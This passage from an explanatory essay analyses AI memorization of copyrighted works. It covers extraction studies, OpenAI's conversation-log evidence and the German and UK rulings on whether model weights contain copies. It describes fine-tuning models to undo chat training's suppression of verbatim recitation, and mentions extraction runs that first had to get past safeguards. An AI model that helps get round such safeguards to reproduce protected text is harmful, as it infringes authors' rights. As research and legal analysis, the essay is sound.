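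OpenAI's other objections do little to rebut the claim that the model had memorized the articles, since the prompts didn't contain the continuations. The model may have learned the text from other websites that had copied the articles, but it is still the newspaper's text. The objections are stronger on whether ordinary users ever receive such outputs and who is responsible when someone deliberately tries to obtain them. The exhibit can't show whether ordinary users receive them, because the *Times* included only successful attempts.

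### Retraining a chatbot to recite

OpenAI and Google let customers fine-tune some of their models by training them further on the customers' own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used these services to fine-tune GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also fine-tuned DeepSeek V3.1. They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o write a detailed summary of each, and trained the models to turn the summaries back into the author's text. Then they gave the models summaries of excerpts from books they had held back from this training, and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt. They tested 81 books by 47 authors.

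Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote its own version of each scene and never matched more than 26 consecutive words of the original. The fine-tuned models reproduced up to about 460 consecutive words verbatim in a single output. DeepSeek, for instance, reproduced more than 400 words of an essay on self-respect from Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*.

In those Didion tests, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on her other books. They got similar results with models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels. Those models reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well for extracting *The Handmaid's Tale*. Murakami's novels don't contain the text of *The Hunger Games*, so if a model fine-tuned on them reproduces pages of that book, it must have learned those pages earlier.

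Liu and colleagues could check this more directly with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta publishes the weights from before and after its chat training. The base model produced up to 2,680 consecutive words of a book. Chat training suppressed nearly all of this recitation, and fine-tuning on Murakami brought much of it back. Chat training seems to have mostly stopped the model from reciting the text without removing it from the weights.

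About 40% of GPT-4o's verbatim runs of more than 20 words came from a part of the book other than the one summarized in the prompt. One excerpt of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. This is fairly strong evidence of memorization, because a summary is unlikely to have supplied the wording of a passage it doesn't describe.

### The disputed 85–90%

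The study's best-known result is coverage of up to 85–90%. Cooper disputes this figure because of the five-word matches, the detailed prompts and the lack of a control on unseen books, though Liu and colleagues did remove five-word phrases that also appear in the prompt. In a September 2026 critique, Cooper also points out that 24 of the 243 book-model combinations have coverage of 20–51% even though no output matches its own excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

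The current version of Liu and colleagues' study still gives the 85–90% figure and doesn't cite the critique. But it includes a breakdown by match length, which Cooper had said was missing. The breakdown assigns each covered word to the longest match that contains it.

| Length of match | Models fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on other authors | Models fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
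| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

The breakdown largely supports Cooper's first objection. Average coverage in the Murakami experiments was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of that came from runs of 50 words or more. Such runs therefore made up roughly 3% of an average book, and about 0.6% in the same-author experiments.

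Some books were far above the average, though. GPT-4o's coverage of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* was 91.9%, and runs of at least 50 words made up 68.9% of the book. Such runs made up 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. These runs are longer than the conventional minimum, so the models did reproduce a large share of a few popular books, although in pieces spread over thousands of outputs.

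The study also includes two checks on false positives. Comparing a book with an unrelated one gave 0.9% coverage, and comparing it with outputs that the fine-tuned models had written for an unrelated book gave 11.1%. Both figures are well below the main results, but neither check addresses Cooper's objection about the prompts, because the models in the second check had summaries of the wrong book. A better control would use detailed summaries of a novel published after the models' training. Nobody has reported one, so the share of coverage due to good guessing remains unknown and could be considerably more than 11%.

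Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models copied more when a summary gave away more of the excerpt. They found almost no correlation across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model. But they measured copying by the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper already accepts that leaked words can't explain the long matches. The test doesn't show whether the summaries inflated the number of short matches.

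A rightholder could therefore use the long runs as evidence that a model had memorized particular passages, but probably should not rely on the 85–90% figure. Cooper wrote the critique after plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the study in court. Cooper is not neutral, having co-written the competing study of production systems and worked until December 2025 for Microsoft, a defendant in the *Times* case. But the study's own length breakdown supports the main criticism.

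Liu and colleagues also argue that the developers trained on complete pirated books. They searched two very large collections of web text for the longest extracted passages and found no exact match for about 90% of those over 150 words. When they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, only about 13% had no match, so most of the long passages were available on the open web in some form. Their theory is plausible because 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or the pirate library LibGen, but that doesn't prove where any one developer got its copy.

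### What extraction costs

The cost of extracting a book depends as much on a company's prices as on what the model has memorized. Ahmed and colleagues paid about 40 times as much per recovered word of *Harry Potter* from Claude as from Gemini, mainly because long conversations with Claude were expensive. Spending more didn't reliably produce more text. They spent $77.12 trying to extract *Frankenstein* from Grok, and the longest match was 275 words. These figures exclude the cost of the opening attempts, including those needed to get round safeguards, and of the trial runs the researchers used to find good settings.

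Liu and colleagues don't report their costs. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs for GPT-4o, one of the three models, cost about $11,500, or $14,400 without a discount for bulk processing. The estimate assumes 810 million tokens of output, enough to fill 8,100 books. Cooper uses it to dispute Liu and colleagues' suggestion that such outputs could replace the originals, arguing that nobody would spend hundreds of dollars on scattered fragments of a book that sells for much less. A buyer would also need the book to write the summaries and to put the fragments in order.

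Testing 81 books cost $11,500, or about $140 each. Ahmed and colleagues paid about as much to extract a nearly complete *Harry Potter* from Claude, but their result is much better evidence that a chatbot could substitute for a book, because their run produced a long, mostly continuous text from a short opening passage. Gemini's $2.44 run is the most awkward for a developer, because it recovered three-quarters of the novel for less than the price of a paperback.

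Extracting a single passage costs far less than extracting a whole book. On Cooper's assumptions, 100 attempts at one excerpt with the fine-tuned GPT-4o cost less than 60 cents, plus a share of the roughly $300 spent on fine-tuning. A few hundred words can be enough to infringe, so a high price for the whole book doesn't protect a developer from a claim over part of it. The price is more relevant to market harm, and to whether a model contains a copy under Lemley and Cooper's test, which requires that the work be "straightforward to extract". Asking Gemini to keep going arguably meets that description, but retraining a model and then supplying a detailed summary of every page probably doesn't.

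Someone who isn't trying to extract text doesn't face these costs. Novelists and software companies fine-tune models to imitate a style, and Liu and colleagues warn that such a model may insert an author's existing sentences when a new scene resembles an old one. The user would have no reason to suspect copying or to check the output against the book.

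## Records of ordinary use: how often chatbots repeat protected text

Measuring how often protected text reaches ordinary users requires searching real conversations, which normally only the company that runs the chatbot has. In a group of New York lawsuits against OpenAI, the court made the company hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's expert searched them for articles from the news publishers who are suing and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction.

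### The dispute over the conversations

Five groups of news publishers, including the *New York Times*, asked OpenAI for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. They then accepted its offer of a sample of 20 million as a first step, according to their motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI removed identifying details from the sample but resisted handing all of it over. It wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers.

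OpenAI (2025) objected that the conversations were private and that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% would contain relevant outputs, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She noted that it was a small fraction of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI keeps and was relevant to the alleged reproductions, damages and fair use, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He found that she had properly weighed users' privacy, given the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order,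 as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. If OpenAI had produced only the conversations its own search found, the publishers couldn't have checked what the search had missed.

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". A less redacted version followed on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

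The publishers have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations it should have kept and wrongly told the court it had no means of searching its records. They say it had collected 78 million conversations, with identifying details removed, by June 2023. OpenAI answers that the publishers have mischaracterized events and are complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's in *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The motion was still pending in September 2026, when the publishers held back their claims over ChatGPT's outputs until the court rules on it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

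### What the experts found

The results for news articles come from OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September. In a separate brief filed the same day, OpenAI (2026) reports the results of searches for 212 books by authors who are also suing.

| Works | Whose expert searched | Reported result | Rate per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | OpenAI's | 24 in 20 million | 1.2 |
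| News articles | The *Times* and Daily News publishers' | 0.00011% | 1.1 |
| News articles | Ziff Davis's | 0.00002% | 0.2 |
| News articles | The Center for Investigative Reporting's | 0.000008% | 0.08 |
| News articles | The Intercept's | 0.000002% | 0.02 |
| Books | OpenAI's | 14 in 20 million | 0.7 |
| Books | The authors' | 31 in 108 million | 0.3 |

OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in a brief of 23 October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

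The publishers' rates probably don't all refer to the same conversations. At the Intercept's rate, the sample of 20 million conversations would contain less than half an instance, so its expert must have searched more conversations than that. The parties also had two older collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, which bring the total to 108 million. Two instances in 108 million would give the Intercept's rate.

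All the figures in the table, including those of the opposing experts, come from OpenAI's briefs. The authors' own motion (Class Plaintiffs, 2026) has a section on reproduction to users, but nearly all of it is blacked out in the public version.

OpenAI doesn't define "verbatim" or give a minimum match length where it reports the news results. It says the longest matches were 29 and 43 words, apparently from different analyses. Memorization researchers usually count only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, so at least some of the searches must have counted shorter ones. For the books, OpenAI's expert counted "verbatim or near-verbatim" text. Twelve of the 14 instances were 32 words or fewer, and the other two were 67 and 122 words.

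OpenAI adds that none of the 14 made up more than 0.017% of a book. This is hard to reconcile with the 122-word match, because the book would need to have more than 700,000 words, over twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*. The correct percentage may be ten times higher, which would still be a very small part of the book.

These matches are much shorter than *The Nation*'s quotations from Ford's memoirs, but in Europe 29 words could easily be enough to infringe if they are original. OpenAI says that deciding whether any particular output infringes would require a separate analysis.

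### From 24 instances to a yearly total

If the sample was random, 24 instances in 20 million conversations give an estimated rate of 1.2 per million, though another random sample would probably have given a slightly different count. Statisticians usually model counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. Under that model, a sample of this size would contain 24 or more instances 2.5% of the time if the true average were 15.4 per 20 million, and 24 or fewer 2.5% of the time if it were 35.7. Dividing these limits by 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.8 per million.

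At the same rate, the 120 million conversations that the publishers first requested would have narrowed the range to about 1.0 to 1.4 per million. The smaller sample gave a less precise estimate, but chance alone is very unlikely to have hidden a rate of, say, 10 per million.

Even a rate this low can produce a large total. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models. If a billion people each started two ChatGPT conversations a week, there would be 104 billion conversations a year. At 1.2 per million, about 125,000 of them (roughly 80,000 to 186,000), or around 340 a day, would reproduce one of these publishers' articles. The total is proportional to the assumed volume, so with 10 billion conversations a year it would be about 12,000.

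This calculation also assumes that the rate has stayed the same since 2024. The lawsuits concern OpenAI's models up to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI says it kept improving its safeguards during 2023 and 2024. Newer models could have a higher or lower rate.

On average, text from each book would be reproduced far more often than text from each article. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million articles, so 125,000 reproductions a year would be about one for every 86 articles. The search for books found fewer instances, but it covered only 212 titles. At the same assumed volume, its rate of 0.7 per million would give about 73,000 reproductions a year, or more than 340 per book. These would surely be concentrated on a few famous books, and most would be only a sentence or two.

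OpenAI can accurately tell a court that ChatGPT reproduces the publishers' articles in one conversation in 830,000, and the publishers can reply that this probably happens many times a day. The low rate helps OpenAI argue that ChatGPT doesn't replace a newspaper, but if an output infringes, its rarity doesn't change that.

### Few users ask for an old article

Most people use ChatGPT for things that have nothing to do with the publishers' articles, and every such conversation lowers the rate. OpenAI says that two-thirds of the *Times* works in the case appeared before 1981, and it argues that people don't use ChatGPT to get copies of old news stories. That is probably right, but if so, a low rate is weak evidence of what happens when someone does ask for one.

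Suppose that 200 of the 20 million conversations included a request for the text of one of the articles, and that all 24 reproductions came from those conversations. ChatGPT would have reproduced some of the text in 12% of them. If 20,000 conversations included such a request, the figure would be 0.12%. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so the experts would have to count the requests as well as the reproductions to tell them apart.

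OpenAI's expert came closer to this in a separate test that used prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles. None of the more than 68,000 outputs reproduced an article. When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. The test used nearly 100 outputs per article, and outputs about the same article aren't independent, so n should be the number of articles. The limit is then 3/710, or 0.4%. The result is therefore compatible with as many as 45,000 of the 10.8 million articles being reproducible with prompts of this kind. It is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely reproduces a typical article, but a random sample of 710 could easily contain none of the few articles that a model has memorized well.

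The fine-tuning study by Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion for books, since GPT-4o reproduced no long passages until they retrained it. Many of the books they tested are famous, so a lack of well-memorized works is less likely to explain the result. But like OpenAI's test, the study doesn't show what real users ask for.

### What the search could miss

A random sample of the conversations OpenAI kept excludes deleted ones, so it isn't a random sample of all conversations. A proposed order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft Corporation* (S.D.N.Y. 2025) records the court's suggestion that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete the evidence. The court observed in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) that OpenAI's position implied no material difference between the deleted and retained conversations.

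The publishers say that OpenAI also replaced about a tenth of the conversations first selected for the sample, because it had deleted some and failed to process others. This probably doesn't change the result by much. Even if those two million conversations had contained reproductions ten times as often as the rest, the rate for the full sample would have been about 2.3 per million instead of 1.2. The billions of conversations that users or OpenAI deleted before the sampling are a more serious problem, because nobody can search them now.

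The sample also covers only the consumer version of ChatGPT, so the rate may not apply to products that other companies have built on OpenAI's models. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed virtually all its records from the interface that software developers use.

The second version of the sample still contained redactions. The publishers say these covered some of their names and web addresses and made searching harder. A redaction in the middle of a copied sentence could also prevent an exact match.

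The news figures in the table all exclude close paraphrases. This may not matter much for news in the United States, because Judge Stein has ruled that similarity in facts and ideas alone isn't infringement. The omission matters more for the novelists, who complain about summaries and outlines of their books.

**Retrieved text.** ChatGPT has been able to search the web since 2023, so some of the matches may come from web pages rather than the model's weights. To tell the two apart, an expert would have to check whether ChatGPT searched the web in each conversation and whether the copied words were on a page it fetched. When OpenAI reports the 24 instances, it doesn't say whether any of them involved a search. If some did, the weights produced fewer than 24. If OpenAI's expert excluded conversations with searches, ChatGPT may have shown users protected text in more than 24 instances. The publishers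 also say that the sample contains too few conversations with searches, and that the older collections contain none.

The conversations come from a production system that OpenAI had trained to refuse requests for copyrighted text and fitted with an output filter, so a low rate of reproduction is weak evidence about what the weights contain. OpenAI cites the low rate as proof that the safeguards are "highly effective", but the rate would also be low if almost nobody asked for the text. To show that the safeguards are responsible, one would have to run the same prompts without them and compare the rates.

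### Whether courts should judge a model by realistic use

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, thinks ordinary use should matter more than extraction experiments. He submitted *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* to the New York court in October 2026 in support of neither side. In it, Sag (2026) argues that "transformativeness is measured by outputs under realistic conditions". A use is transformative if it has a new purpose or character, which counts in its favour under the first fair use factor.

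He starts from earlier cases in which courts allowed companies and libraries to copy whole works for search tools and plagiarism detection. He reads them to mean that such technical copying doesn't replace the original as long as it doesn't communicate the author's expression to a new audience. It is then fair use unless it significantly harms the market. If a court accepts this, 24 short matches in 20 million conversations should matter more than the passages that the publishers' experts extracted from OpenAI's models using over 250 million prompts.

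The case law gives his argument only partial support. In the Google Books case, which Sag relies on, the court considered what someone could recover with determined effort as well as what ordinary readers would see. Google displayed only short snippets, but the plaintiffs' experts had pieced together as much as 16% of a book. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge took into account that experts could get no more than 50 words of the plaintiffs' books out of Meta's models. Both results helped the defendants, so neither court had to decide how to rule if ordinary users rarely saw protected text but an expert could extract most of a book.

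It is also unclear what counts as realistic. The standard could be the average ChatGPT conversation, or one in which the user wants the article. For an open-weight model, realistic conditions presumably include running it without the developer's filters, since anyone who downloads it can do so.

Six days before Sag's brief, the publishers argued against fair use on the ground that OpenAI copies articles for the same purpose as the originals, to deliver news to readers, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). On that view, a low rate of verbatim copying doesn't help OpenAI much, because a chatbot can replace a news report without repeating a sentence of it. The publishers also argue that OpenAI didn't need news articles in particular to build a capable model, and that it has the burden of disproving market harm. OpenAI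 replies that if a reader gets only the facts from ChatGPT, copyright doesn't protect the publishers against the lost sale.

The authors raise a different objection. They say each act of copying needs its own justification, so OpenAI can't excuse downloading their books from a pirate library by pointing to what ChatGPT later shows its users. Stein had not ruled on the parties' motions by early November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

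Sag's standard seems reasonable for judging a product's purpose and whether it replaces the original, since both depend on how people use the product. It helps much less in deciding whether the weights are a copy, because a model that millions of people use only for recipes and emails might still meet the statutory definition.

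## Rulings in Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Judges in Munich have twice held that a model's weights reproduce protected works. GEMA, the German royalty society, brought both cases, and the judges ruled without any records of how ordinary people use the products. A week before the first Munich ruling, a judge in London rejected a claim that an image generator's weights were an infringing copy.

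### Nine lyrics and a plain request

GEMA gathered its evidence by questioning ChatGPT. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), it used GPT-4 and custom agents built on GPT-4o, and got back lyrics that were sometimes exact and sometimes slightly altered. GEMA sued over nine songs, including Kristina Bach's recent hit "Atemlos", Reinhard Mey's older "Über den Wolken", and a Christmas song and a birthday song by Rolf Zuckowski.

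One of the prompts asked ChatGPT to reproduce the chorus of "Atemlos". The prompt names the song but doesn't quote its lyrics, so the user can't have supplied them. According to an editorial headnote in the official text of the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), judges may conclude that a model has memorized a work by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. They do so under section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, which lets them weigh evidence freely.

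Bird & Bird report that OpenAI didn't dispute training on the lyrics, which left chance as the only innocent explanation. The court ruled out chance because of the songs' length and complexity. It had no negative control, but it hardly needed one for complete lyrics. If each token of a 200-token lyric had a probability of 0.3, as in the earlier example of ordinary prose, the whole lyric would have a probability of roughly 3 in 10¹⁰⁵. Repeated refrains make real lyrics more predictable, but not nearly enough to make chance plausible. The court's reasoning would be weaker for a single line of a chorus.

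### Why the lyrics counted as fixed in the weights

European law defines reproduction more broadly than the American statute defines a copy. Article 2 of Directive 2001/29/EC covers "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that under section 16 of the German Copyright Act, a reproduction is any physical embodiment of a work that can make it directly or indirectly perceptible to the human senses.

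The court found that the lyrics were embodied in the model's parameters. OpenAI had argued that the parameters hold only patterns, and that GEMA should have to identify the specific data in the model for each lyric. The judges left open how memorization works and whether "storing" is the right word for it. They relied on the fact that the lyrics were, in Taylor Wessing's translation, "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied in it". It made no difference that the lyrics exist only as probabilities spread across many parameters.

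The lyrics were also indirectly perceptible, because anyone could read them by typing a prompt into ChatGPT. The court rejected OpenAI's objection that the chatbot merely strings together likely words and doesn't always give the same answer. Its reasoning closely resembles Cooper and Grimmelmann's functional reading of the American statute. A plain request was enough to produce the lyrics, so the judges didn't have to decide how to treat a work that came out only once in a thousand attempts.

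### Why the mining exception failed

The court divided model building into phases. The text and data mining exception can cover copies made while collecting texts and converting them into a machine-readable corpus, because this step prepares for automated analysis. Software may then analyse grammar, common terms and the relationships between words, and the results can go into the model's parameters. The judges held that memorized lyrics go beyond this because the model contained the works themselves as well as information about them.

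The exception assumes that preparatory copies do not affect an author's ability to exploit the work, as CMS explains. A model that reproduces the lyrics on request interferes with that ability. OpenAI argued for a more innovation-friendly reading, but the court considered the wording too clear to allow it.

OpenAI also relied on implied consent, but it weakened this defence by describing memorization as a rare error. The court reasoned that songwriters can't have consented to something that they had no reason to expect and that OpenAI itself called an error.

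Commentators disagreed about what the exception still covered. Meese reads the judgment as limiting it to the preparation of the corpus, which would leave training uncovered. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), Open Future reads the judgment as confirming that the exception covers training as long as the model doesn't memorize the works. On Meese's reading, developers would need another legal basis for training even a model that memorized nothing.

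### OpenAI's liability and the orders

The court rejected OpenAI's argument that users are responsible for the outputs, because OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the architecture and operated the models, while the users' simple prompts had determined very little of the output. The court accepted that a user who "provoked" an output could take over control and responsibility, but found that this had not happened here.

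The outputs infringed the right of reproduction. They also infringed the right of making works available to the public, because anyone with an internet connection could request the lyrics at any time. Outputs in which ChatGPT had added made-up words still infringed, because the songs were recognizable.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in the model and in outputs. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or imprisonment. OpenAI must also pay damages and disclose how extensively it used the lyrics and what it earned from them. The judges rejected only GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

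An output filter could stop ChatGPT from displaying the lyrics, but it wouldn't satisfy the order about the model because it would leave the weights unchanged. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes that order as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany, so OpenAI could presumably comply with it by running the model elsewhere, though it still couldn't show the lyrics to German users.

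The judgment isn't final. The same summary lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described it as under appeal in August 2026. The lower court saw no need to refer questions to the CJEU because it thought the CJEU's broad view of reproduction left no doubt.

### Criticism of the ruling

Wolters Kluwer's two-part critique *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the court misunderstood machine learning and mislabelled memorization as reproduction. Its second part compares a language model to a neutral tool and argues that the person who elicits and exploits a protected text should bear the main responsibility. The developer would owe a duty of care to install reasonable safeguards, and would be liable for negligence if it didn't.

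The proposal about safeguards is reasonable as policy, but the comparison with a neutral tool fits the facts poorly. The critique attributes most of the evidence to "very specific prompts". A user who asks for the chorus of a named song specifies what they want but supplies almost none of the text, whereas someone using a photocopier has to put the lyrics on the glass.

Scholars also disagree about whether European law treats memorization as reproduction. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, describes the Munich court's view that it does as the prevailing one among German and international scholars. A minority, represented by Leistner and Antoine, places memorization outside the reproduction right. If the higher court in Munich adopted the minority view, OpenAI might avoid liability for memorization in the model's weights but still be liable for the text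 ChatGPT displayed.

### Six songs and up to 176 attempts

On 31 July 2026 the same chamber decided a case against Suno, an American company whose generator turns text prompts into finished songs. The protected works were much harder to obtain than in the earlier case. Conventus Law reports that GEMA sued over six compositions, including "Atemlos" again, "Daddy Cool" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". This time the claim concerned only the music.

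GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, a musical style and a title. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, and repeated the same prompt until they got the output they relied on. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* gives the number of prompts for each song.

If GEMA stopped at the first match, these numbers give a rough estimate of the extraction probability. At the lower end of each 95% range below, that many attempts would have only a 2.5% chance of producing a match. At the upper end, there would be only a 2.5% chance that every attempt before the last would fail.

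| Song | Identical prompts | Estimated chance per attempt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 0.6% | 0.01–2.1% |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 0.8% | 0.02–3.0% |
| Another of the six | 14 | 7% | 0.2–25% |
| Another of the six | 12 | 8% | 0.2–28% |
| Another of the six | 8 | 13% | 0.3–41% |
| Another of the six | 4 | 25% | 0.6–71% |

One success per song is very little data, so the ranges are wide. The success rate for "Atemlos" could be from well below the 0.1% threshold that Cooper and colleagues used for books to about twenty times that threshold. The comparison is also loose because a recognizable melody is easier to match than 50 exact tokens.

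The chamber nevertheless held that one matching output per song proved memorization. Lyrics limit where the stressed notes can fall, but a composer could set the same words to entirely different music, so the original melody had to come from the model. Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs by repeating its prompts so often. The judges answered that repetition doesn't steer a model, because the input, parameters and resulting probabilities stay the same each time.

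That is right about steering, but repetition makes a coincidental match more likely. If a model that had never encountered a melody had a one-in-a-million chance of producing it on each attempt, the chance over 176 attempts would be about one in 5,700. That is still small, and the songs are long enough that a coincidental match of the whole melody is very unlikely. But nobody knows how likely a match is for a short, simple refrain. GEMA or Suno could have measured this with a negative control, by entering the lyrics of songs released after training and counting how often the generator produced their melodies. The chamber declined to appoint an expert and did its own note-by-note comparison of the music.

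### Repeatability and the rights that depend on it

Suno argued that a reproduction requires a stable storage state that someone can address and read out repeatedly. The chamber found that full access to the parameters would satisfy this requirement, and added that the reproduction right doesn't require repeatable playback anyway. It noted that the model gives identical results for identical inputs and internal states, and that a separate selection step then adds randomness. It compared the weights to a progressively stored JPEG, whose information is scattered through the file, and to an MP3, which discards sounds that people can't hear.

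The judges had earlier described ChatGPT as taking over the lyrics completely. For Suno, they required only that the parameters retain part of a work's actual content, because an audio model discards detail by design.

The number of attempts mattered for only one of the rights at issue, the right to make a work available to the public under section 19a of the German Copyright Act. A work is available in this sense when people can access it at a time of their own choosing. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) explains that the chamber held GEMA hadn't proved this because a user might need 176 prompts to reach the song. GEMA won instead under the more general right of communication to the public, because Suno held the songs ready for retrieval by offering the model. The chamber considered that act complete even if nobody retrieved them.

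The same extraction probability was too low to show that users could access the work on demand but high enough to show that the weights contained a copy. These conclusions are compatible because a model can contain a copy that users can't retrieve whenever they like.

The chamber's argument about the size of the audience is less convincing. It reasoned that because Suno had about 2.2 million visitors in October 2024, even a match in one of every 4 or one of every 176 attempts would reach a public. But those rates apply only to people who enter the lyrics of one of these songs, and most visitors presumably ask for something else. The judges also mentioned online tutorials on making cover versions with Suno, which are better evidence that some users enter such lyrics.

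### If memorization can't be prevented

In the Suno judgment, the chamber answered the question on which Meese and Open Future disagreed. In the chamber's view, the mining exception can apply to the training of generative models. It covers copies needed for the analysis, such as converted files and back-ups, but not a work that remains in the finished model. The chamber added that if developers can't prevent memorization with current technology, training on protected works falls outside the exception altogether.

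Taken literally, that would exclude most large language models trained on books or songs. Every model that Cooper and colleagues tested on Books3 reproduced at least some text, though often only a copyright notice, and nobody can yet guarantee that a new model will memorize nothing. The chamber may not have intended so broad an exclusion, since it also wrote that not all models memorize their training data. It also rejected the exception because Suno had circumvented a technical barrier to download recordings from YouTube and so lacked lawful access to them.

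The chamber held Suno itself responsible for the outputs, provided that the model had memorized the works and reproduced them in response to open-ended prompts. Conventus Law points out that steering prompts would need a different analysis, closer to the one for online platforms. A prompt that describes a melody interval by interval would surely count as steering. A prompt that quotes half a page of a novel and asks for the rest is harder to classify, because the quotation pushes the model towards one book but doesn't contain the words that follow.

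Because the training took place in the United States, the judges applied American law to it and rejected Suno's fair use defence. They didn't decide whether the weights are copies under American law. Suno can appeal.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claims that the training and the outputs infringed its copyright. It had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts behind the disputed outputs.

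The main remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement. British law forbids people to import or deal in an "infringing copy" if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. An imported article can qualify if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition because its makers had copied Getty's photographs during training, even if the finished model contained none of them.

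Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article needn't be a physical object, so a file of weights stored in the cloud could be an infringing copy. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has at some point contained a copy of the work. In an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, a memory chip had been an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. Stable Diffusion's weights changed as the training software processed the photographs, but they never held any of them, and by the end of training, she wrote, "the model does not store any of those works".

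She relied on expert evidence that the model learns statistical patterns and could not store its whole training set. The images took up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times the size of the 3.44-gigabyte weights. The training collection, LAION-5B, had more than five billion images, so the weights would have less than one byte per image.

This argument rebuts a claim that the model contains all its training data, but not a claim that it contains particular works. The same 3.44 gigabytes could hold more than 60,000 small JPEGs of 50 kilobytes each, if they held nothing else. Suno similarly argued in Munich that its parameters couldn't hold even 1% of the training data, and the chamber replied that GEMA's claim concerned only six songs. Judge Smith accepted that models can memorize, as the experts had found with watermarks, which appear on a great many images. But according to Taylor Wessing,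 she had no evidence that the model had memorized any of the copyright works in the case.

Getty won a limited victory on trade marks because some early versions of the model had generated its watermarks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to reverse the copyright decision. If the court accepts the argument Getty made at trial, British law will be stricter than the Munich judgments, because a model trained abroad on unlicensed photographs could be an infringing copy even if it had memorized none of them.

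### Do the rulings conflict?

PPC Land treats the London and Munich decisions as opposite answers to the same technical question. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* warns against this reading because the courts had different evidence. Taylor Wessing also thinks the cases differ more in what was proved than in legal principle.

| | GEMA v OpenAI | GEMA v Suno | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Text | Music | Images |
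| Evidence of memorized works | Lyrics obtained with plain requests | One recognizable output per song after 4 to 176 attempts | None for the copyright works |
| Question about the weights | Do they reproduce the lyrics? | Do they reproduce the music? | Are they an imported "infringing copy"? |
| Answer | Yes | Yes | No |

The German and English courts reached different results mostly because they had different evidence. GEMA would probably have lost in Munich too without proof of memorization, since both of its victories depended on outputs that matched particular songs. If Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion reproduced one of its photographs almost exactly after a short caption, Judge Smith could have found a copy without changing her test.

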